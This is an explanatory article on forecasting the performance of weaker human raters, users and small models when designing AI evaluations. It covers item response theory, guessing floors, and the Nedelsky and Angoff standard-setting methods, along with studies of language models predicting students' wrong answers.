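# Predicting how weaker raters, users and models will perform when designing AI evaluations

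## What it means to predict a weaker solver

Evaluations of AI systems often depend on people or models that know less than the person designing the test. Companies pay human raters to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Customers and patients ask AI systems questions and act on the answers. Developers give small, cheap models the same tests as large ones. The designer has to predict how these people and models will perform, and is usually an expert or has help from a much more capable model. The weaker solver is the person or model whose behaviour the designer wants to predict. The stronger solver is the expert or more capable model that makes the prediction, or whose own behaviour is the basis for it.

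A bad prediction can spoil an evaluation without anyone noticing. Raters who cannot solve a question will still give a verdict, and the designer will record it as a label even if it is hardly more accurate than a coin toss. A chatbot can give a correct answer that the user misreads or ignores, in which case its test score overstates how much it helps. Small models can score above chance by luck. On a test of 100 four-option questions, blind guessing earns 25 on average, and 33 or more slightly less than one time in twenty. A small model that scores 29 may be guessing on every question, so a designer who wants to compare small models needs some idea beforehand of whether they will score higher than guessing is likely to produce.

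Experts' sense of what is easy is not enough to predict how other people will perform. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of elementary tasks. Every candidate question had to pass a review confirming that it was easy to solve with common sense or plain perception. Four people then tried each of the 315 candidates with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. On 64 questions, a fifth of the set, at least two of the four people answered incorrectly. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers across the whole set to human error rather than flaws in the questions.

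### What to predict, and how to score the prediction

A designer may want to predict a weaker solver's total score, which items (single questions or tasks) it will miss, or which wrong answers it will give. A forecast can be right about the total score and completely wrong about the rest. For example, if a solver gets 50 of 100 items right, a forecast that it would get only the other 50 right has the correct total but is wrong about every item. Writers of multiple-choice exams care which wrong options, called distractors, people pick, because a distractor that nobody picks makes the item easier than it looks.

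A forecast of a weaker solver's performance can be judged in three ways. Rank agreement is how well the predictions order the items from easy to hard, regardless of their absolute level. Level error is how far the predicted scores are above or below the real ones. Error-profile match is how well the forecast predicts which items the solver gets wrong and which wrong answers it gives. All three assume a notion of item difficulty, which is always relative to a stated population, such as ten-year-olds, nurses, or models of a certain size. The simplest measure of difficulty is the share of that population that gets the item right.

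Suppose an expert forecasts how novices will do on five items with options A to D, and the novices then sit the test.

| Item | Forecast share right | Actual share right | Distractor the expert expected to be most popular | Most popular distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% | B | B |
| 2 | 90% | 55% | C | A |
| 3 | 85% | 45% | D | D |
| 4 | 80% | 35% | A | C |
| 5 | 75% | 20% | B | D |

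The expert ranked the items perfectly, so the rank correlation would be 1, but the predicted scores were much too high. They averaged 85%, while the novices averaged 45%. The expert predicted the distractors correctly in two of five cases. Subtracting 40 points from every forecast would correct the average but not the individual items, because the forecast for item 1 would be 15 points too low and the forecast for item 5 would be 15 points too high.

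This expert's forecast is useful for some tasks but not others. It is fairly reliable for picking the 50 hardest items out of a pool of 500, because that requires only rank agreement. Deciding whether novices can serve as raters requires knowing how often they will be right, and someone who relied on this forecast would hire people who get item 5 wrong four times in five. Error profiles matter most when a stand-in replaces the real person. A simulated user, which is a language model playing the human who talks to the system under test, may fail as often as real customers do but at different things, and then it tests the wrong parts of the system.

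### The ordering assumption and the missing floor

The easiest way to predict a weaker solver's results is to use the stronger solver's own results as the forecast. This relies on the ordering assumption, which is that a stronger solver gets right everything that a weaker one gets right. Psychologists call a test with this property a Guttman scale, after Louis Guttman. On such a test, solvers and items can be ranked on a single scale, and a solver gets right every item up to its own level and none above.

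Suppose a strong model answers 70 of 100 items correctly. If the ordering assumption holds, a weaker model will also miss the 30 items that the strong model missed, so it can score at most 70. The assumption doesn't set a minimum score, because the weaker model could answer any number of the other 70 items correctly, from none to all.

A floor estimate, the least that a weaker solver will score, therefore needs a further argument. On multiple-choice tests, the usual argument is based on guessing. A solver that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option items right on average, and one that can rule out two options and guesses between the rest gets half right (the Nedelsky method of setting pass marks builds on this step). Guessing can also raise a weaker model's score somewhat above the cap, which applies to what the model knows. If it guesses blindly on the 30 items the strong model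 missed, it will get about seven or eight of them right.

A solver who half understands the topic can score below the guessing floor, because good distractors look right to them. For this reason, when Land and Bikel (2026) fitted curves to the answers of 114 models in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, they let the lower limit of each curve fall below the chance rate. The argument also assumes that the solver gives an answer. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, hit its output limit before answering on 2.0% of attempts, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, on questions about subjects such as coffee mugs and neon signs. These small effects matter when the designer needs to predict whether a model will score 25% or 28%.

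### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Real solvers do not climb ladders so neatly. They have lapses and lucky days. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that Georg Rasch, Frederic Lord and Paul Lazarsfeld pioneered independently in the 1950s, handles this by giving each solver a probability of success on each item. The simplest version is the Rasch model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

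P is the probability of a right answer and exp is the exponential function. Ability and difficulty share one scale. A solver whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance, and every further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The two-parameter version adds a number *a* for each item, its discrimination:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (ability − difficulty)))

Discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The Rasch model fixes it at 1 for every item. When *a* is very large, the curve becomes a step from certain failure to certain success, so the strict ordering assumption is a special case. When *a* is zero, ability makes no difference, and when it is negative, stronger solvers do worse than weaker ones.

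An item's discrimination, meaning how well it separates able pupils from struggling ones, is hard to judge by reading the item. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset for testing how well language models understand school exercises and the pupils who do them, includes a task in which models compare items on discrimination. Every model scored below chance, and the best, Qwen3-80B-Thinking, got 46.9%. The suggested explanation is that the models took harder items to be more discriminating, although an item that nearly every pupil fails barely separates them.

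As long as *a* is positive, a more able solver is more likely to get any given item right. This is a probabilistic form of the ordering assumption, so a weaker solver can sometimes get an item right that a stronger one gets wrong. For example, three solvers of ability 0, 3 and 6 might attempt an item of difficulty 1.

| Ability | Chance of a right answer, p | p(1 − p) | Answers needed to match one from the solver of ability 0 |
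|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.10 | about 2 |
| 6 | 0.993 | 0.007 | about 30 |

The solver of ability 3 is far better than the solver of ability 0, but it still fails on 12% of all occasions, and so on 12% of the occasions when the weaker solver succeeds. A strong model can therefore be expected to miss some items that a weak one solved. Such failures count against the softer assumption only if they happen more often than the 12% rate predicts, or if they keep happening on the same items.

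### How little a strong solver's answer reveals

The third column of the table shows why strong models' answers are a poor measure of what is hard for weak models. Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown number. For one answer under the Rasch model, it equals p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the solver answers correctly. It peaks at 0.25, when the solver has an even chance, and falls towards zero as the outcome becomes more certain. An answer from the solver of ability 6 carries about a thirtieth as much information as one from the solver of ability 0.

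The standard error of an estimated difficulty is roughly one over the square root of the total information. For this item, it would be about 0.23 with a hundred independent answers from solvers of ability 0, but about 1.2 with a hundred from solvers of ability 6. With an error of 1.2, difficulties within one standard error of the estimate would give a weak solver of ability 0 anywhere from a 10% to a 55% chance of success.

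Compare the item of difficulty 1 with another of difficulty 3. The solver of ability 0 gets the first right 27% of the time and the second only 5% of the time, so the two are quite different questions for novices. The solver of ability 6 gets them right 99.3% and 95.3% of the time. Suppose a designer doesn't know which of the two items they have and considers each equally likely. Learning that the strong solver got it right should shift their odds only slightly, from even to about 1.04 to 1 in favour of the easier item.

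The strong solver's wrong answers seem to be better evidence of difficulty than its right ones, but they are rare and may have other causes. If difficulty were the only cause, a wrong answer would be seven times as likely on the harder item as on the easier one (4.7% against 0.7%). *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026), which argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, borrows from educational testing the idea of a slip probability, the chance that a solver with every skill an item requires still gets it wrong. If the strong solver has a 5% slip probability on every item, it will miss the harder item 9.5% of the time and the easier one 5.6% of the time, and the ratio falls from seven to 1.7. Slips also weaken the cap on the weaker solver's score, because a strong solver's failure limits the weaker one only if the item was beyond the strong solver's ability.

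Running a strong model thirty times costs little, but it can't replace testing thirty independent solvers if the model's errors repeat across runs. Jo and Wilson argue that, although human test theory treats mistakes as random noise, AI errors shift systematically with phrasing, formatting, settings and context. Results from Kelly and colleagues support this. Their benchmark groups questions into families of four close variants, and its strictest score requires a model to answer all four correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers in a row. The five best models averaged about 97% on single attempts. If their errors had been random, they would have got sixteen in a row about 60% of the time, but they did so 85.8% of the time. Many of the failures were concentrated on particular questions. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models tested failed on the same variant, while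 the other three variants caused almost no trouble. On a question like that, thirty runs of one model provide closer to one independent answer than thirty.

The informative answers come from solvers near the ability level the designer cares about. When such solvers are unavailable, designers try to simulate them, for instance by using a proficiency prompt that tells a capable model to answer as a less able person would, or by training one model to imitate a weaker one.

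### Do AI models keep to the order?

Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) tested the ordering assumption directly on language models in *A Geometric Lens on LLM Abilities Through Joint Embedding Item Response Theory*. They took the recorded answers of 112 models on ten benchmarks and fitted the two-parameter formula to 3,000 items, allowing *a* to be negative. If a single ability governed the results, nearly all items should have had a clearly positive *a*. Many had an *a* at or below zero, and a substantial number of others were close to zero, though the researchers give no exact share. The fitted curves also matched the results poorly. They predicted that practically all the models would succeed or practically all would fail on 1,275 of the 3,000 items (42.5%), but the models were unanimous on only 80 (2.7%).

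They then compared sets of correct answers. For each pair of models they computed the fraction of the weaker model's right answers that the stronger one had missed:

R = (items the weaker model got right and the stronger got wrong) / (items the weaker model got right)

Under the strict ordering assumption, R is zero for every pair. On MathQA and GSM8K, two sets of mathematical word problems, R was well above zero for many pairs, so the strict form is false. This is weaker evidence against the softer form, because luck and lapses produce a positive R even when every item follows the Rasch formula exactly, as the 12% in the worked example shows.

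Another result in the same work is harder to attribute to luck. Yao and colleagues replaced the single ability score with a vector for each model and each question. The length of a question's vector is its difficulty, and a model's ability on that question is the length of the model's vector projected onto the question's direction. The Rasch formula then uses those two numbers. For each question in a held-out test set, they used this method to pick the model most likely to answer correctly, based on the question's text alone. The method scored 65.17%, while the best single model scored 55.58%. No such method could beat a model that was best at everything, and nobody can predict a lucky guess from a question's wording, so the gain of about ten points reflects real and repeatable reversals. Most of the gain comes from differences in subject or format, however. Using the best model for each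 benchmark already gave 61.95%, which leaves about three points for finer differences between questions.

The single scale still has some value. When the researchers fitted the Rasch model to the test answers and scored it on those same answers, it reproduced 81% of them. Letting discrimination vary added only half a percentage point. Versions with dozens of abilities reached 90% or more, but with so many free parameters, some of that improvement must come from fitting noise.

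Stronger models do worse on some items partly because the answer key is wrong. Land and Bikel looked for this pattern in 19,164 items from seven benchmarks. For each item, they tested whether the responses fitted better with a curve on which very able models end up always right or one on which they end up always wrong. The always-wrong curve fitted better for 874 items, about 4.6%. Of those, 81% turned out to be mislabelled or to have no single defensible answer, against 3% of the rest. In one case, the response labelled as better said that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. That leaves fewer than 200 items, under 1% of the total, where the key was sound and stronger models still went wrong more often.

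This figure is probably an underestimate. Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 judge the labels by weighing the opinions of several other strong models, so a mistake that strong models share could be counted as an error in the key. Their test also looks for curves that slope the wrong way, so it would miss many items whose curves are flat. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) found both kinds in MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge exam. On one item, success correlated at 0.84 with the score on the rest of the exam. On two others the correlation was near zero or negative, and some models that did well elsewhere did worse. Still, a designer who finds a contrary item should check the key before building a theory on it.

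The ladder also implies that a single solver that can do a hard item should be able to do an easier one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on the models of the time in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, using 732 pairs of questions in mathematics, coding and instruction following. They built each hard question from an easy one, so that the steps needed for the easy question were a proper subset of those needed for the hard one. For example, the easy question might ask how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the hard one how many windows there are if each bedroom has two. Their consistency score is the probability that a model gets the easy question right given that it got the hard one right. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 92.2%, and Baichuan2-7B-Chat lowest, at 51.0%. Success on the hard question was still informative even for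 the weakest model, raising its chance of solving the easy mathematics question from 28.4% to 50.1%.

Those models are obsolete, but newer ones fail in the same way. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered well-known logic and mathematics puzzles to make the answers trivial. Reasoning models that excelled at the originals tended to fail on the trivial versions, in ways that suggested they were recalling the originals. In late 2026, Kelly and colleagues attributed 8% of wrong answers to models that overlooked a changed detail and either solved the familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. They also found that a mid-range model, Gemini 4 Neon, had a higher sixteen-in-a-row score than the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon (85.8% to 80.5%). Each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so this particular reversal could be due to chance.

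The order of difficulty differs most clearly between people and models. Kelly and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 types of elementary task. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. The researchers had kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had failed, so the absolute scores of the two groups are not comparable and the correlation may not carry over to ordinary questions. Within the final benchmark, the questions that all four people solved were no easier for the models than those that only three solved (89% against 93% accuracy). A designer who discarded every item that a strong model missed, assuming human raters would miss it too, would lose many counting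 and reading tasks that people do well and keep the deduction puzzles that they find hard.

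## The Nedelsky method of ruling out answer options

Exam boards had to predict how weaker candidates would perform long before AI developers had to predict this for weaker solvers. To choose a pass mark, a board that licenses nurses or accountants estimates the score of a borderline candidate, an imagined test taker who only just deserves to pass. In 1954, Leo Nedelsky proposed building that estimate from judgements about individual answer options. By the early 1980s, many licensing and certification boards were using his method, according to Kastrinos and Livingston's *A Study of the Reliability of Nedelsky's Method* (1982), a report for the American test maker ETS.

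Experts in the subject apply the method in four steps:

1. They picture the borderline candidate. Nedelsky was thinking of grades and called this person the F-D student, on the line between an F, which fails, and a D, which just passes.
2. They read each question and strike out every wrong option that this candidate would recognise as wrong.
3. They assume that the candidate guesses at random among the options left. If *k* options are left, counting the right one, the chance of a right answer is 1/*k*.
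4. They add up these chances over all the questions.

Expected score = 1/*k*₁ + 1/*k*₂ + … + 1/*k*ₙ

In Kastrinos and Livingston's description of the second step, judges eliminate the options that the weakest D student *should* be able to reject. An expert with high expectations will eliminate more options under that instruction and so predict a higher score. This may suit a board setting a standard, but a designer who wants a forecast has to ask which options weak solvers *will* reject.

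Suppose an expert applies the method to ten questions with four options each.

| Number of items | Options struck out on each | Options left | Chance of a right answer | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The borderline candidate's expected score is 5, twice the expected score from blind guessing, but the actual score varies with luck. If every assumption holds, the candidate gets 5 or more about 64% of the time and 6 or more about 34% of the time. Nedelsky allowed for this by letting the pass mark depend on how often the borderline candidate ought to pass.

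### When the remaining options give a real floor

Now suppose the expert is right about every option struck out, but on each of the middle four items the remaining distractor is a common misconception that 70% of borderline candidates choose, leaving 30% who answer correctly. Those four items now yield 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 points instead of 2, so the true expected score is 4.2. Although the candidates have ruled out half the options on these items, their 30% success rate is only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among all four.

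*FoundationalASSIST* gives an example of such a distractor. When asked for 1/2 + 1/3, many pupils add the numerators and the denominators separately and get 2/5. A pupil who believes this procedure is correct has no reason to guess and will pick 2/5 whenever it is an option, however many other options they can rule out.

If candidates reject every option the expert struck out, and no remaining distractor is more popular than the right answer, at least 1/*k* of candidates will answer correctly, where *k* is the number of options left. This is because the shares of those options add up to 100%, and the right answer's share is the largest or tied for the largest, so it can't be below the average of 1/*k*. The right answer can still reach this floor when a distractor is more popular. For example, with three options left, the right answer might get 40% and the distractors 50% and 10%, which still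 puts the right answer above the floor of 33%. But if a tenth of candidates choose options the expert struck out, the guaranteed share drops from 1/*k* to 0.9/*k*.

If an expert leaves in an option that nobody would choose, the estimate will be too low, but it is still a valid lower bound. Striking out an option that candidates do choose can push the estimate above what they will score. A designer who needs a lower bound should therefore have experts strike out an option only when they are sure no candidate would choose it, while one who wants the most accurate forecast has to weigh both mistakes equally.

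Ruling out options more cautiously does not protect against a shared misconception, because the misleading distractor is already among the options that remain. The risk is worst on well-made tests, because skilled question writers base their distractors on errors that learners make. Before relying on a floor of 1/*k*, a designer should check whether a half-informed person would prefer any of the remaining distractors to the right answer.

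### How well experts do it

Kastrinos and Livingston tested whether judges are consistent by having experts judge alternate forms of a test. The forms shared 25 items, so each expert judged those items twice. The experts' pass marks differed greatly from one another, and strict experts were strict both times. The second time, the experts tended to set higher pass marks, which under Nedelsky's formula means that on balance they struck out more options. They also left different wrong options unmarked.

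Stable differences between judges are easier to deal with than random ones, because a designer can measure each judge's severity and correct for it, or use a panel large enough for the differences to average out. The changes in which options judges left unmarked are more worrying for item-level predictions. If a judge strikes out two options on one item and none on another, then does the reverse in the second round, the total stays the same but the predictions for both items change. Kastrinos and Livingston suggested a two-stage judgement procedure. Their study measured reliability, so it can't show which set of pass marks was closer to what borderline candidates would score.

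Melican's *Accuracy of Option Elimination Prediction* compared experts' predictions of which options students would eliminate with students' real answers. Seven experienced instructors rated 35 four-option algebra items that 227 college students had taken in 1987, at the start of an introductory statistics course. After learning how the other judges had rated the items, the instructors rated them again. In the second round, their difficulty estimates correlated slightly better with actual difficulty, and they predicted more accurately which options minimally competent students would eliminate. Melican concluded that judging options one by one can lead to accurate assessments of how plausible they are, and that repeated rounds may be worthwhile. The support for that conclusion is modest, because the gain was small and came from seven people rating one algebra test.

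Experts can also contradict themselves, for instance by giving a hard item a higher chance of success than an easy one. *A latent trait method for determining inconsistencies* (van der Linden, 1981) measures this with the Rasch model, which estimates each item's difficulty from real answers. The sum of an expert's ratings implies an ability for the borderline candidate, and the model then gives that candidate's chance of success on each item. The differences between those chances and the expert's ratings show how inconsistent the expert is, but a consistent expert could still have the wrong borderline candidate in mind.

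*Assessing Inconsistencies in Standard Setting with the Angoff or Nedelsky Technique* (van der Linden, 1982) reports results from a 25-item physics test taken by 156 tenth-grade pupils. Eighteen of the items fitted the Rasch model satisfactorily. Nine judges used Nedelsky's method and eight used the Angoff method, in which experts directly estimate a borderline candidate's chance of answering each item correctly. Both groups made serious errors, but the Nedelsky judges' errors were considerably larger.

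Part of that difference probably comes from Nedelsky's scale. On a four-option item, the only possible ratings are 0.25, 0.33, 0.5 and 1. An expert who thinks the candidate has a 75% chance must either leave one distractor in and record 0.5 or strike it out and record 1. If the true chances were spread evenly between 25% and 100%, an expert who always chose the nearest available rating would be wrong by more than nine percentage points on average. Adding a fifth option doesn't help, because the only new rating is 0.2. Averaging across a panel can reduce the error, since the average is 0.75 if half the experts strike out the last distractor and half leave it in.

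The gap may also lower pass marks, if experts choose 0.5 to avoid claiming that a weak candidate will never get the item wrong. Subkoviak, Kane and Duncan (2002) noted that Nedelsky's method had consistently tended to give the lowest pass mark in earlier comparisons. They added that the lower marks weren't necessarily less accurate, because none of those comparisons had included a correct pass mark to check against. In *Setting Standards and Detecting Intrajudge Inconsistency Using Interdependent Evaluation of Response Alternatives*, Chang, Van Der Linden and Vos had judges evaluate the options in relation to one another, as candidates do when solving an item. This gave higher pass marks than Nedelsky's method in three experiments.

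### Elimination as a matter of probability

In Nedelsky's method, experts assume that a borderline candidate either always recognises a given option as wrong or never does. In the late 1990s, Verstralen and Verhelst replaced this assumption with a statistical model in which the probability of recognising a wrong option rises with ability. *The Nedelsky Model For Multiple Choice Items* (Bechger, Maris and colleagues, 2003) sets out the model's mathematics for Cito, the Dutch institute for educational measurement.

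In the Nedelsky response model, every distractor works like a small Rasch item of its own. The chance of recognising it as wrong follows the Rasch formula, with the distractor's difficulty in place of the item's. At a given ability, a solver recognises or misses each distractor independently of the others, never rejects the right answer, and guesses at random among the options that survive. The chance of a right answer comes from going through every possible set of survivors, multiplying the probability of that set by one over the number of options in it, and adding up the results. For a four-option item whose distractors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, the model gives these values:

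| Ability | Chance of recognising each distractor as wrong | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27%, 12%, 5% | 29% |
| 0 | 73%, 50%, 27% | 46% |
| 2 | 95%, 88%, 73% | 80% |

Predictions can now fall between 0.5 and 1, and a designer can use one set of distractor difficulties to make them for solvers of any ability. With enough recorded answers, the designer could estimate those difficulties from one group of solvers and use them to predict how a weaker group will perform, provided the same distractors are hard for both groups.

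Bechger and colleagues prove that, in this model, the chance of success approaches that of blind guessing as ability falls and approaches certainty as ability rises. They also prove that, at every ability, a distractor that is harder to recognise as wrong is more popular than an easier one, and the right answer is more popular than any distractor. The condition for a real floor therefore always holds in the model, and no choice of difficulties can reproduce the item on which 70% of candidates prefer a wrong answer.

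To allow for such items, Bechger and colleagues add a number for each distractor, here called *t*, that expresses how attractive it is compared with the right answer. For an item with two options, the formula becomes:

P(right answer) = *g* + (1 − *g*) × P(recognising the distractor as wrong), where *g* = 1 / (1 + *t*)

When *t* is 1, people who fail to rule out the distractor are equally likely to choose either option. The misconception in the ten-item example has a *t* of 7/3, so *g* is 0.3. As *t* grows without limit, the chance that people who fail to rule out the distractor choose the right answer approaches zero.

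Bechger and colleagues show that for two-option items, different combinations of ability, difficulty and attractiveness can give exactly the same chances of a right answer, so answer sheets alone aren't enough to tell whether a distractor is hard to rule out or strongly attractive. Giving each distractor its own discrimination would solve this problem in principle, but simulations of a closely related model suggest that estimating these values would require a huge sample.

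According to Bechger and colleagues, knowing which options a solver ruled out before choosing would reveal far more about ability than knowing which option the solver chose. They say the chosen option reveals only slightly more than whether the answer was right. *MCQ*, a short note on multiple-choice scoring, describes a test format that records which options test takers rule out. They mark every option they are sure is wrong and earn a point for each wrong option marked, but they get nothing for the item if they mark the right answer as wrong. A designer who used this format on a small group of weak solvers could check an expert's eliminations one by one.

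### Predicting wrong answers with language models

Human experts are slow and disagree with each other, which is a reason to have a language model strike out the options instead. The model would have to predict which wrong answers tempt weaker solvers and which ones they reject. Recent work tests models on both tasks using real students' choices, with mediocre results.

In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) compared the probabilities that Qwen and LLaMA models gave to wrong options with the shares of students who chose them. They used 3,202 four-option questions from six subject areas, and at least 50 students had answered each question. For five models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the correlations were between 0.28 and 0.37. Even the highest accounts for only about 13% of the variation in students' choices. The correlations fell to between 0.13 and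 0.18 when the models assessed the text of each option without seeing the others, so a designer who tries this should show the model all the options together.

The same models did better when Liu and colleagues considered only the questions a model got wrong. On those, the models picked the students' most popular distractor between 49% and 59% of the time, against 33% by chance. However, this gives no prediction for the questions a model gets right. The largest Qwen model matched the students most often, at 59.3%, but it answered only 435 of the 3,202 questions incorrectly. The smallest, less than a hundredth of its size, matched them 51.6% of the time but got 1,781 questions wrong, so it is the better source of plausible wrong answers.

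Asking a model directly which distractor is most popular works less well. *FoundationalASSIST* gave four models 236 school mathematics questions with the right answers, and they identified the pupils' most popular distractor between 35.5% and 47.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% for random choice. With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of about six points, so only two models were clearly better than chance.

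The same models also had to name the *least* popular distractor, which is close to what Nedelsky's experts do when they strike out an option. Their scores ranged from 20.5% to 39.7%, and three of the four were below chance. The test itself may explain some of these low scores. The researchers accepted questions with as few as ten responses, and when hardly anyone got a question wrong, no pupil may have chosen several of the distractors, which makes the choice of the least popular one arbitrary. They also counted unreadable replies as wrong. Still, these results give no sign that a model can identify the options that pupils would reject. The reasoning version of Qwen3-80B did worse than the ordinary version on both tasks, scoring 40.2% rather than 47.9% on the most popular distractor and 20.5% rather than 39.7% on the least popular.

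Another approach is to have a model answer as many different pupils and count how often they choose each wrong answer. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Take Out Your Calculators*, using questions from the American national school assessment in mathematics. The simulated pupils predicted fairly well which questions were hard, but their most popular wrong answer matched that of real pupils on only about 31% to 47% of items. The paper gives the chance rate as 25% for four-option questions and 20% for five-option ones, but these figures count the right answer as a possible pick. A random pick among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time, and the weakest models did no better than that.

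Training a model on students' real choices helps a little. In *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2025) trained a small model to predict which of two distractors more students had chosen, using computer science questions from a South Korean learning platform. Hundreds of people had answered most of the questions. The model was right 67.5% of the time, against 50% by chance. Without that training, GPT-4o was right 64.9% of the time with the best prompt and 50.6% with the worst. Lee and colleagues describe their model's accuracy as comparable to that of human experts, based on two data science professors who judged 60 pairs. If experts are no better than this, Nedelsky panels also have only a moderate sense of which options tempt people.

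A model can rate how plausible each option is instead of making a yes-or-no decision about it. In *Synthetic Student Responses* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how plausible each wrong option would be to students, from 1 (nonsensical) to 5 (highly tempting). The average and highest ratings were two of the inputs used to estimate the question's difficulty. Graded ratings fit the probabilistic version of Nedelsky's idea better than striking out options does, and they can flag a wrong option that may be more attractive than the right answer.

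The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of all of these and may do better. But size alone brought little improvement in Liu and colleagues' results, where the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model correlated slightly less well with students' choices than the 14-billion-parameter one. For now, a designer who uses a language model as a Nedelsky judge should check the options it rules out against real answers from a sample of the weaker solvers before relying on the resulting floor.

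### Extra options in AI benchmarks

Designers of AI benchmarks sometimes add answer options to lower the score a model can get by guessing. Going from four options to ten cuts a blind guesser's expected score from 25% to 10%. But extra options lower a weak model's guessing score only to the extent that it cannot rule them out. If it can rule out all six new options, it guesses among the original four, and its expected score is still 25%. If it can rule out three of the ten, it guesses among seven, and its expected score is about 14%. Exam researchers such as Cizek and O'Day, in *Further Investigation of Nonfunctioning Options in Multiple-Choice Test Items*, call options that almost nobody chooses "nonfunctioning".

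Language models can easily write extra options, but they are weak at predicting which distractors people will choose, so they have trouble telling which new ones will work. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o write three new distractors for each of their questions. Their trained ranker placed an average of 1.45 new distractors among the three most plausible, which suggests that the new ones were about as tempting as those people had written. The ranker gets one pair in three wrong, so the count is only a rough guide to what students would choose.

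Elimination may be a large part of how models answer multiple-choice tests. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* that a language model may choose the least incorrect option without identifying it as distinctly correct. Suppose a small model takes a test of 100 ten-option questions, can rule out five wrong options on each and guesses among the rest. It will score 20 on average. A blind guesser would reach that score only about once in 500 attempts, so a designer who compares it with the average of 10 expected from blind guessing might wrongly conclude that the model knows some of the answers.

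To find the real floor, a designer can give the questions to several models near the level of interest and count how often they choose each option. Options that hardly any of them pick shouldn't count towards *k*. The counts also show where models choose a distractor more often than the right answer, and for those questions even 1/*k* is too high. The counts can mislead if a model favours one answer letter regardless of the options' content, so the designer should shuffle the options between runs.

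## The Angoff method with human and AI panels

A judge using Nedelsky's method can give a four-option item one of only four ratings. The Angoff method, which William Angoff proposed in 1971, removes that limit. Judges consider each item as a whole and estimate the probability that a borderline candidate would answer it correctly. Judges who find this difficult can picture 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would get the item right (Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart, 2023, *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*). Most British medical schools use the method for their final exams.

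Many exam boards use a modified version with two rounds of rating:

1. The judges settle on a description of the borderline candidate and practise on a few items.
2. Each judge rates every item alone.
3. The judges see one another's ratings, usually discuss them, and rate the items again. Some boards also show them real exam results at this point.
4. The board averages the ratings for each item and adds up the averages to get the pass mark.

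Suppose three judges finish their second round on a three-item test with these ratings.

| Item | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | 1.80 | 2.20 | 1.70 | 1.90 |

The pass mark is 1.9 out of 3, so a candidate needs two right answers. In the first round, judge B rated item 3 at 0.90, which would have made the pass mark 2.0. B lowered the rating after a colleague pointed out that students often confuse two of the options.

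Angoff judges can account for a misconception that most borderline candidates share by giving the item a low rating, such as 0.30. But the sum of the ratings is a borderline candidate's expected score, not a floor, so many borderline candidates will score below it even if every rating is right.

### Deciding who is borderline

A pass mark can't be right or wrong in the way a prediction can. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a teaching text from the American National Council on Measurement in Education, cites a definition of standard setting that avoids referring to a "true" pass mark. On this view, a board follows a rational procedure to make a decision that depends on judgement. The individual ratings, however, are predictions about a group of people, so once the board has specified the group, it can compare the ratings with that group's answers.

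Boards often leave that group vague. *Angoff anchor statements*, a review of the instructions given to judges, found that the imagined candidates may be described as minimally acceptable, competent, proficient or qualified. One medical school defined a minimally competent graduate as someone who meets the standard by the smallest possible margin. The review notes that this could be circular, since the judges are supposed to be setting the standard. A designer of an AI evaluation can avoid the problem by naming a real population, such as second-year nursing students or customers who have never used the product.

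### How accurate the experts are

In *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty* (Impara and Plake, 1998), 26 sixth-grade teachers estimated how their own pupils, 724 in all, would do on each item of a 50-item science test. Their estimates were more accurate for the pupils as a whole than for the borderline group, but not very accurate for either. A designer who has never met the solvers will probably do no better than teachers who had taught them. In a study published in 1997, Impara and Plake had found that teachers could judge the relative difficulty of items very well but not the absolute difficulty. An Angoff pass mark is a sum of absolute estimates, so judges can rank the items well and still set the wrong mark.

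According to research that Tavakol and colleagues cite, judges tend to overestimate students on hard items and underestimate them on easy ones, so their ratings cover too narrow a range. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* describes this "reversion to the mean" as a particular tendency of novice assessors. Suppose that 95%, 65% and 30% of borderline candidates actually get the three items in the example right. Their expected score is 1.9, as the panel predicted, but the panel's estimates were 15 percentage points too low on item 1 and 20 too high on item 3.

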